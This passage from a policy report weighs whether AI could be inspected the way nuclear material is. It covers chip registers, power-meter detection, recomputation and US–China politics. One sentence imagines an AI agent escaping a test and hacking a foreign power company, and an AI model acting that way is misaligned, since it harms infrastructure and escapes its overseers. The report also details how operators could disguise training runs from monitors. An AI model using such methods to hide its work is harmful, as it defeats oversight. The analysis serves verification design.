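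Her criticism is fair to the New Delhi text but less so to the Paris Declaration, because an outsider could check whether a company had published its models' known risks or whether the public repository existed. A company that broke those promises would risk only embarrassment.

### Whether promises can harden into law

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, defended the New Delhi commitments as "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build on them until they had binding law. International organisations have turned voluntary schemes into binding ones before. In 2005 the IMO adopted voluntary audits of how well states apply its shipping rules. It made the audits obligatory in 2016, after states had had about a decade to get used to them. However, the Carnegie Endowment notes that the IMO has almost no power of its own to enforce the rules.

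Human rights law took longer. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principles. The two main treaties based on it did not come into force until 1976.

The IAEA also grew stronger with time, although it was founded by treaty and so never depended on soft law alone. It had existed for 11 years when governments concluded the NPT in 1968 and gave it a much larger task. Supporters of an AI agency have a reasonable argument here for starting with a weak one. But the Carnegie Endowment attributes the NPT's success largely to the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries that wanted civil nuclear technology had no other supplier, so they had to accept the conditions. Today a country that dislikes American conditions on AI may be able to turn to China.

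Other promises remain non-binding. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply it, and the rest faced no consequences. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, they extended those talks to 2028, so even if the talks succeed, they will have taken 14 years.

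These periods are very long for a technology whose leading models become outdated within a year. If the Paris Declaration became compulsory as quickly as the IMO's audits did, its signatories would face checks in about 2037. The framework that Guterres has asked for by November 2027 would come much sooner, but it would still be voluntary.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris text before they could sell in a country's market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mottley also wanted a condition of sale, requiring a switch that would let her government cut off a model in an emergency. Each country could pass such a law without waiting for the others. A market as small as Barbados would have little influence over a large developer, so the idea depends on big buyers acting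 together. They would also have to replace phrases such as "where appropriate" with duties that a court or regulator could enforce.

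## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

A regulator can enforce a rule only if someone can check whether a company has followed it. IAEA inspectors check by counting and measuring nuclear material. Many critics of an "IAEA for AI" think inspectors could do nothing comparable for AI, even if every government let them in.

### The technical objection

The objection appeared within weeks of OpenAI's call for an agency. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepted that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material. But he wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states would have to agree on the threat before acting together. Digital Watch's summary of his article, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds that private companies dominate AI and that AI is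 hard to safeguard because it is intangible.

Later that month, Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) set out the physical differences more fully. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, an analyst at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, similarly said that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be "practically impossible", according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The critics' case has four main premises.

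First, copying a model costs almost nothing. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. Nuclear accountancy would not detect this theft, because it relies on finding that material is missing. Afina and Lewis also point out that bomb materials have unique signatures, so inspectors can expose secret work from tiny traces. Computing need not leave such traces. A chip used to train a forbidden model may look like any other chip once its owner has wiped the memory.

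AI also has too many uses to monitor them all. Kozyulin mentioned the number of users and the many systems developers can build AI into. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) observes that, by contrast, the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a single kind of weapon.

A third difficulty is that the developers are private companies, which hide their methods from competitors. Kozyulin expects the most advanced work to be secret, so inspectors would depend on what a developer chose to show them.

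Finally, civil and military AI work look alike, and no instrument can detect whether a training run will produce a chatbot or a hacking tool. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

Kozyulin is probably right about a comprehensive ban, since somebody would have to watch every user. But the detailed plans for an agency would require much less monitoring. Under Belfield's plan, inspectors would check only how a few companies train their largest models.

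### Which differences matter

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them raise the same objections, as well as the speed of AI development and disagreement about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because scholars also use it to borrow concepts, learn what is likely to fail and make ambitious proposals respectable. Her argument supports studying nuclear history more strongly than it supports sending inspectors into data centres.

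The works she reviewed disagree about inspection. Several doubt that anyone could verify AI as thoroughly as nuclear material. Mauricio Baker, in a 2023 study of arms control, thought the difficulties might shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors had already handled if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips but acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no parallel to a developer publicly releasing a model's weights.

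The number of users hardly matters to an agency that checks only training, because users do not train frontier models. Private ownership is an obstacle, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already works with private industry. The similarity between civil and military work is a more serious obstacle. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from a Cold War missile treaty that rivals must make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. A limit on training compute partly avoids this problem because it can apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose.

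Unlike nuclear material, an AI model can be copied freely, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. Inspectors might establish how a company trained a model, but they could not find every copy once the weights had spread.

### Counting the machines

Belfield replies to such critics that training takes place in a physical facility, where outsiders can count the chips and measure the electricity. He compares training to enriching uranium in centrifuges, where inspectors watch the process as well as the product. He estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so an agency could ignore phones, cars and ordinary computers.

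He expected training to become even more conspicuous. In 2024 he wrote that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's then-leading H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day run of that size would take about 64 million chips. That number is plausible, but an H100 can draw 700 watts, so 64 million of them would need about 45 gigawatts. To use only 5 gigawatts, developers would need chips about nine times as efficient, a much longer run, or a combination of the two.

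Belfield's example of a large site is a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station. He projects a data centre that would use five times as much power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. That sum looks attainable given the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of American spending on compute clusters in 2026 alone, although several companies share that spending. Even if the projection proves too high, a company could hardly hide a site that used 1 gigawatt.

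Finding the building is only the beginning. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the developer produce its model and the model's outputs in the way it declared?
2. Does the model meet the agreed requirements, such as passing a safety test?
3. Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
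4. Does anybody have hidden data centres, or a large number of chips scattered over many places?

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but warned in July 2025 that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until much more research had been done. Researchers have since tested some of these methods, mostly on a small scale.

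### Chip registers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register of chips much like Belfield's, in which each sale would require a new entry. Starting one should be fairly easy, because TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Belfield's timed challenges to chips could help to verify the register. He writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but he greatly understates the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 8,000 kilometres further away would take about 80 milliseconds longer. That delay should be easy to detect, but the test cannot locate a chip whose owner has disconnected it.

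The obstacle to inspecting AI in the way nuclear material is inspected is mainly legal. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. It rates the feasibility of compulsory lists of a data centre's hardware as low, because no international body has the power to demand them. Whoever set up a new register would also have to find the chips that companies had already bought.

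Smuggled chips would also be missing. Belfield thought in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, while AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling matters more for smaller training runs that might later become dangerous than for the largest runs, which would require a smuggler to obtain tens of thousands of chips.

### Inspectors at the gate

Under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that the inspectors watched every truck that left the gate for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could also watch the gate of a data centre, but someone can send a model out over a network cable without passing them.

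*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that might help with inspection. It would sit on a data centre's cable and record all traffic in and out, making it harder for a company to train a secret model there and then send it elsewhere. According to the paper, the device would not directly prevent secret work inside the building. Data could also be hidden in customers' requests to a model, since these can contain almost anything.

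Inspectors would therefore need to leave instruments in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require members to accept continuous checks on chip use at declared sites. It suggests security features in the chips, tamper-proof cameras and inspectors. It also considers limiting the numerical precision of calculations to help distinguish AI from other work.

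Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties made between 1959 and 2015. Inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to one another. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring for AI. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data showed something odd or a government asked.

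Staffing would be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors for nuclear and chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that hired 200 engineers at the bottom of that range would spend $100 million a year on their salaries. Governments could afford this, but it would be awkward for an international body with ordinary pay scales. Inspection procedures would also need constant revision, because AI changes substantially every six to 24 months, while the 1997 rules for chemical weapons inspectors still largely work.

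### Power meters and satellites

During training, chips typically calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use has no such steady rhythm during inference, the work of answering users' requests.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an outsider could distinguish training from permitted work, meaning inference and idling, on one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson put a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He taught a detector to recognise permitted work without showing it any training, then hid training in five ways, for example by alternating it with inference.

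The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The method worked only when the original recording contained nothing but permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work that set the alarm level, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An agency would therefore have to control the chip's software while making the recording. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise.

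Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem in a large data centre. If 50,000 chips each caused one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the agency would receive about 5,700 an hour. It could monitor a random sample of chips, or respond only when many chips raised the alarm at once, as they probably would in a large training run. But nobody has yet shown that the experiment works on thousands of connected chips.

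A simpler way to detect AI training would be to put a single meter on the power supply to the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the rhythm of training in the power readings, even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. In the paper's simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged inference 1 per cent of the time.

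They then tried eight ways of hiding a training run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm almost disappeared. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model equally well by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same increase applied to the 90-day run in the earlier example, the run would take 174 to 330 days on the same chips. A rival would have more time to catch up, and the meter would have more chances to detect the run.

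These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues took their power data from a mathematical model of a data centre rather than measurements of a real one. The program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm. It covers only synchronous training, in which all the chips keep in step.

Satellites could help find data centres that a government had not declared, because a 1-gigawatt site needs large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a photograph cannot show what the chips are computing, and a small data centre may look like a warehouse. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and published information less robust than their six main methods, so they treat them as supplements.

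### Checking what a cluster computed

A verifier could also repeat some of the work. The company would record its code, its data and the state of the model at regular intervals, and give the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would expose any later change. The verifier would then choose parts of the work at random, run them again on chips it trusted and compare the results.

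A sample would usually be enough, as with the racks in a data centre. If a company had falsified 1 per cent of its records, a verifier who repeated 300 randomly chosen parts would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

Repeating a company's calculation can give a slightly different answer even if the company reported it honestly, because chips round off numbers as they calculate, and different types of chip may do so in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check both inference and fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) that allows for these small differences. A dishonest company could try to hide extra work within that margin.

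*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that the margin for rounding errors may be unnecessary for inference. Cankaya wrote software that imitated the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip and reproduced their results exactly. The rounding errors then became evidence of which chips and software the company had used. The paper did not show the same for a frontier training run.

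By repeating the work a company declared, the agency can confirm that the company did it, but not that it did nothing else. To detect undeclared work, the agency would have to compare the declared work with the total that the chips could have done, perhaps with the help of power meters. If a meter shows that chips were busy when the company said they were idle, the agency can test the company's explanation by repeating the work it describes.

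The verifier would also need access to the company's most valuable secrets, including the weights. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side repeat the work on chips it trusts and cross-check the results under strict controls. The paper describes a design for equipping existing data centres but does not test it in one.

Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have already demonstrated a way of checking private data without seeing it, according to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*. The parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on data that each of them kept private. The method relied on the security features of recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks those features are good enough for commercial models, but warns against assuming that they could resist a determined attempt by the United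 States or China to break them. For the most sensitive work, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides would oversee.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two larger trials that have begun. It was written after a group of leading AI figures asked the American government in July 2026 to support verification tools. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a system that records network traffic and repeats the work on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. Both companies have reason to be optimistic about technology they are developing, so the team's results will be more persuasive than the companies' forecasts.

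The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years. That seems reasonable, given the experiments of 2026. But none of those experiments has involved a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips and an operator with the resources of a state.

### A threshold that keeps falling

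Even a perfect count of computing power would become less useful as developers found more efficient ways to train models. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows what a developer would need to reproduce that ability if better methods cut the computing power required by a factor of three or six each year, rates chosen only for illustration. The number of chips is for a 90-day run at the same speed as before.

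| Years later | Threefold fall: FLOP | Chips needed | Sixfold fall: FLOP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

After three years at the slower rate, the run would need 27 times less compute and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the faster rate it would need 216 times less, and a developer could do it on about 19 servers of eight chips each. A satellite would not detect them, and a power meter outside a large office might not either. Faster chips would further reduce the number of servers needed.

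The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which a state might make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to a policy brief from PRCP (2024), a research centre in Prague. If all 440 kilograms of the enriched uranium that inspectors cannot see in Iran is at 60 per cent, it contains about ten significant quantities. Better software will not change that figure, but PRCP calls the equivalent amount of compute "a moving target".

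An agency could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to inspect many more companies. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. If inspectors checked only those sites, they would no longer be able to monitor this ability after a little over three years at the slower rate, or just under two at the faster one.

Those years would still be valuable. The first developer to reach a new ability would probably need the most compute, so inspectors could see the training run and testers could examine the model before others could copy it. Governments could use the time to fix software weaknesses the model had found, for example. The agency would give early warning, whereas nuclear safeguards can cover the same material for decades.

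### Released models and scattered chips

If the first developer published the model's weights, even that period of warning would disappear, because anyone could download the model, change it and use it without a large training run. An agency could demand tests before publication, but it could not recall the copies afterwards.

Open-weight models also weaken control over chips. AI Frontiers argues that if open-weight models released soon after the leading ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to collect restricted chips. The argument is strongest for ordinary uses. A state that wanted the world's most capable model would still need a large cluster to train it, and inspectors might find that cluster.

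Developers could also divide a training run between sites. The 32,000 chips in the first row of the table would fit into 40 data centres with 800 chips each, all below the licensing limit that Trager and colleagues suggest. The agency could respond by counting each company's total chips rather than those in each building. A register would make this possible, unless the company had bought the chips through several other companies.

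Scattered chips would have to exchange data over long distances, which might slow training and would give inspectors another signal to look for. If the sites were not synchronized, however, the power meter Kimpson and colleagues designed might miss them. Baker and colleagues include scattered collections of chips among the things an agency must rule out. Staff testimony might be more useful for this than another sensor.

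### What inspectors could still cover

Inspection is most practical for new training runs that use thousands of chips for several months in known data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their study to computing on that scale. An agency could learn how many chips were there, whether they were in use and, if current research succeeds, whether the declared work accounted for their activity.

Inspection could start with methods that need little new technology. A large training run involves many people, any of whom might report a breach. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as nearly ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. A government that can imprison whistleblowers can deter them, so the programmes would need safe ways for staff to make contact from abroad.

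Krawec gives her highest rating to a public database of news reports, research papers, company announcements and records of hardware shipments. The IAEA has a similar system, which adds new items twice a day for its analysts to check. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. It would miss activity that was well hidden, but it could show that a company had bought far more chips than its declared work required.

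Even with these methods, inspectors would not know whether a properly declared model was safe. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must separately decide whether a technical rule, such as a limit on operations, addresses the danger that worries governments. The Australian Institute of International Affairs published a blunter version of the objection: "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." That is true of the finished model, but it does not rule out inspecting the data centre that trained it.

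## Whether the United States and China would accept an agency

Methods for checking data centres are of little use if the governments that control the sites keep inspectors out. According to the UN scientific panel's figures, an agency without the United States and China could inspect only about a tenth of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers. It could inspect about a quarter if only China joined, and about 85 per cent if only the United States did. Neither country is likely to let inspectors in while the other refuses.

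### What each country would give up

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who manages relations with China, said in a television interview on 20 November 2026 that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On the same day President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using SI to mean super intelligence.

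A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits. Suppose every country agreed to stop at the level of today's best models. Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, by ChinaTalk's estimate, so they could keep improving for about that long while American companies had to stop, and the American lead would disappear.

A country that is catching up would object to a limit on the speed of development. If both countries slowed to half their present speed, China would need 12 to 14 months, instead of 6 to 7, to reach the level that American developers have now. Chinese officials might well suspect that the Americans had proposed the limit to prolong their lead.

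Limits on computing power raise the same difficulty. In the table, the United States starts with 75 units and China with 15, in proportion to their present shares.

| Rule | United States | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75 | 15 | None from either country |
| Each country halves its computing power | 37.5 | 7.5 | China still has only a fifth as much as the United States |
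| Both accept a ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | The United States gives up 60 units and China gives up none |

China already takes this view of nuclear weapons. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that three-way nuclear negotiations would be "neither fair nor realistic" for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

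The United States and China would more easily accept safety rules that left their relative positions unchanged. Both would benefit, for example, if neither country's models could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Even under such rules, if the leading country was six months ahead and spent two months testing each model, it would lose about a third of its lead unless its rival provably did the same.

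The case for inspection therefore depends on what the two governments fear most. If they think the winner of the AI race will dominate the loser, each has a reason to continue even if the other stops. If they are more afraid of an AI system that nobody can control, each would prefer to stop as long as the other did too, and inspectors could confirm that the other had stopped. Leaders of both countries now speak of the danger of losing control of AI, but their policies mostly follow from the fear of losing the race. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

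### Soldiers in the data centre

Military use of AI makes it harder for either government to grant foreigners access. Frudd reported that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. China's armed forces have made "intelligentisation", or the adoption of AI, one of their official goals. Neither government will readily show foreigners how its weapons work or what its analysts can do.

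An agency could exempt military work, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but a developer with the army's help could then move a forbidden training run onto the exempt chips. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 50,000 chips says that 10,000 of them do secret work for the army. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, those 10,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly one and a half times what GPT-4's training took.

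Without an exemption for the military, even a simple instrument could reveal its secrets. A power meter might show that the army was suddenly using its chips much more, which would be valuable information for a rival during a crisis over Taiwan.

The United States excludes sites with direct national security significance from its voluntary agreement with the IAEA. This does little harm to the agency's work, because everybody knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and the inspections are not meant to find them. An AI agency, by contrast, would be looking for dangerous training in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to claim a military exemption.

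### The American position

Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council that September. In New Delhi in February 2026, he rejected global governance of AI altogether.

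The Trump administration does accept some checks on AI companies, provided the checks are American and voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but it is not enforceable in court.

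An external auditor could do some of an international inspector's work, such as checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures. If the companies keep their promise, they will get used to having outsiders examine them. But an accord between the president and American companies cannot reassure China, because it gives China no way to check what those companies are doing.

Until October 2026, the US administration blocked Britain's AI Security Institute from getting early access to American models, which showed how closely Washington guards them even from an ally. The reversal is mildly encouraging because it shows that the administration can change its mind about foreign testers. But it can also withdraw its permission at any time, and inspectors from a body with Chinese and Russian members would be much less welcome than British ones.

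Another of Trump's policies would make an agency even more dependent on American consent. He said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At present, an agency could visit American-owned data centres in other countries that joined it, but if Trump carried out his threat, any new American-owned centres would be in the United States.

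Trump's other statements that month were harder to interpret. On 19 November, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, later that day, he said that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The next day he announced "joint guardrails, the two of us".

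These statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies more than to rules. In a deal between two leaders, each keeps a veto and no official from a third country needs to enter a data centre. An agency would take away some of that control, even if its rules were the same.

A permanent agency would also have to survive changes of government, and Trump has two years left in office. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 take part. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, just as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

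### The Chinese position

China's government says it wants international governance of AI with the UN at its centre. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, it supported discussions at the UN about creating an international institution for AI. It also criticised technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls. China's idea of fair governance therefore includes better access to chips.

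Xi has since become more specific about safety. In summer 2026 he said AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, Daily Sabah reported. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Each country could do all of this for itself, and none of it commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

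China risks little by supporting a UN agency as long as the United States opposes one, because Beijing would have to decide whether to admit inspectors only if Washington agreed to admit them. China would then have secrets to protect. For example, inspectors who compared the chips in a Chinese data centre with an international register might find smuggled American ones, and their report would help the United States close the smuggling route.

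In Shanghai in July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned of an AI "monopoly" and announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization. It would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later China and 28 other countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

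The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Under the agreement, it will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", Xinhua reported. A month before the signing, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and a response to poorer countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. Neither account mentions inspectors, compulsory tests of AI models or penalties, so the organisation does not appear to carry out inspections. Its main job is to share technology, and it may later help to write standards.

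The World AI Cooperation Organisation's approach suits most of its members. Laos and Togo have no frontier laboratories to inspect, but they could use training and free models. China gains partners who may buy its technology and support its proposals at the UN. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a commentary on Chinese policy, contrasts the organisation's open, development-minded approach with an American one based on export controls.

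The Shanghai organisation's members could give it more powers, and China might find its inspectors easier to accept than any others. But the United States would be unlikely to admit them. China has just as much reason to distrust an agency made up of American allies, which Belfield thinks is the most likely kind.

### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

The two governments have made more progress by dealing with each other directly. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi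 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had met to create a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI-related threats, Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, the United States could explain that this was an accident before China treated it as an attack. China would still have to take the explanation on trust, because the dialogue gives neither side a right to examine the other's evidence.

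The leaders were due to work out the details in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they announced little that anyone could check. Trump did not describe the "joint guardrails", give a timetable or explain how they would apply to the two countries, KJZZ reported. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The Chinese side reported a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

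The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single lorry without human approval would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

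Xi himself spoke in more general terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports him as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

The understanding builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other major military actions would be a real advance if both governments confirmed it in the same words, but it would be very hard to verify. An officer who takes two seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is technically involved in the decision, and no inspector could tell by inspecting a data centre whether he had thought about it.

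Bessent insisted that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against that month's American rule on remote access to chips, and the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A dispute over chips or minerals could easily disrupt talks on AI safety.

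Chips may also be a weaker incentive than they were. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own. A promise to sell more H200s would therefore win few concessions. China might concede more in return for the newest chips, but Trump said in November that he wanted to sell it only "older chips".

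George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively simple compared with AI and semiconductors (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He suggested that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easy. That approach is sensible, but farm trade would not give either government experience of letting foreigners into its data centres.

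### Reasons to think they might accept

Supporters of an agency reply that rivals have accepted inspectors before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did through the IAEA. China joined the IAEA in 1984, when its relations with the United States were much better than they are now, and its voluntary agreement on inspections took effect in 1989.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a stronger precedent because its inspections are compulsory for every member. The United States and China both ratified it in 1997, and inspectors visit private chemical plants in both countries. Both governments have therefore accepted compulsory inspections of their industry, but they did so to ban weapons they were willing to give up, and neither wants to give up advanced AI. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

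Both countries also signed the New Delhi declaration, which is weak evidence because it required almost nothing of them.

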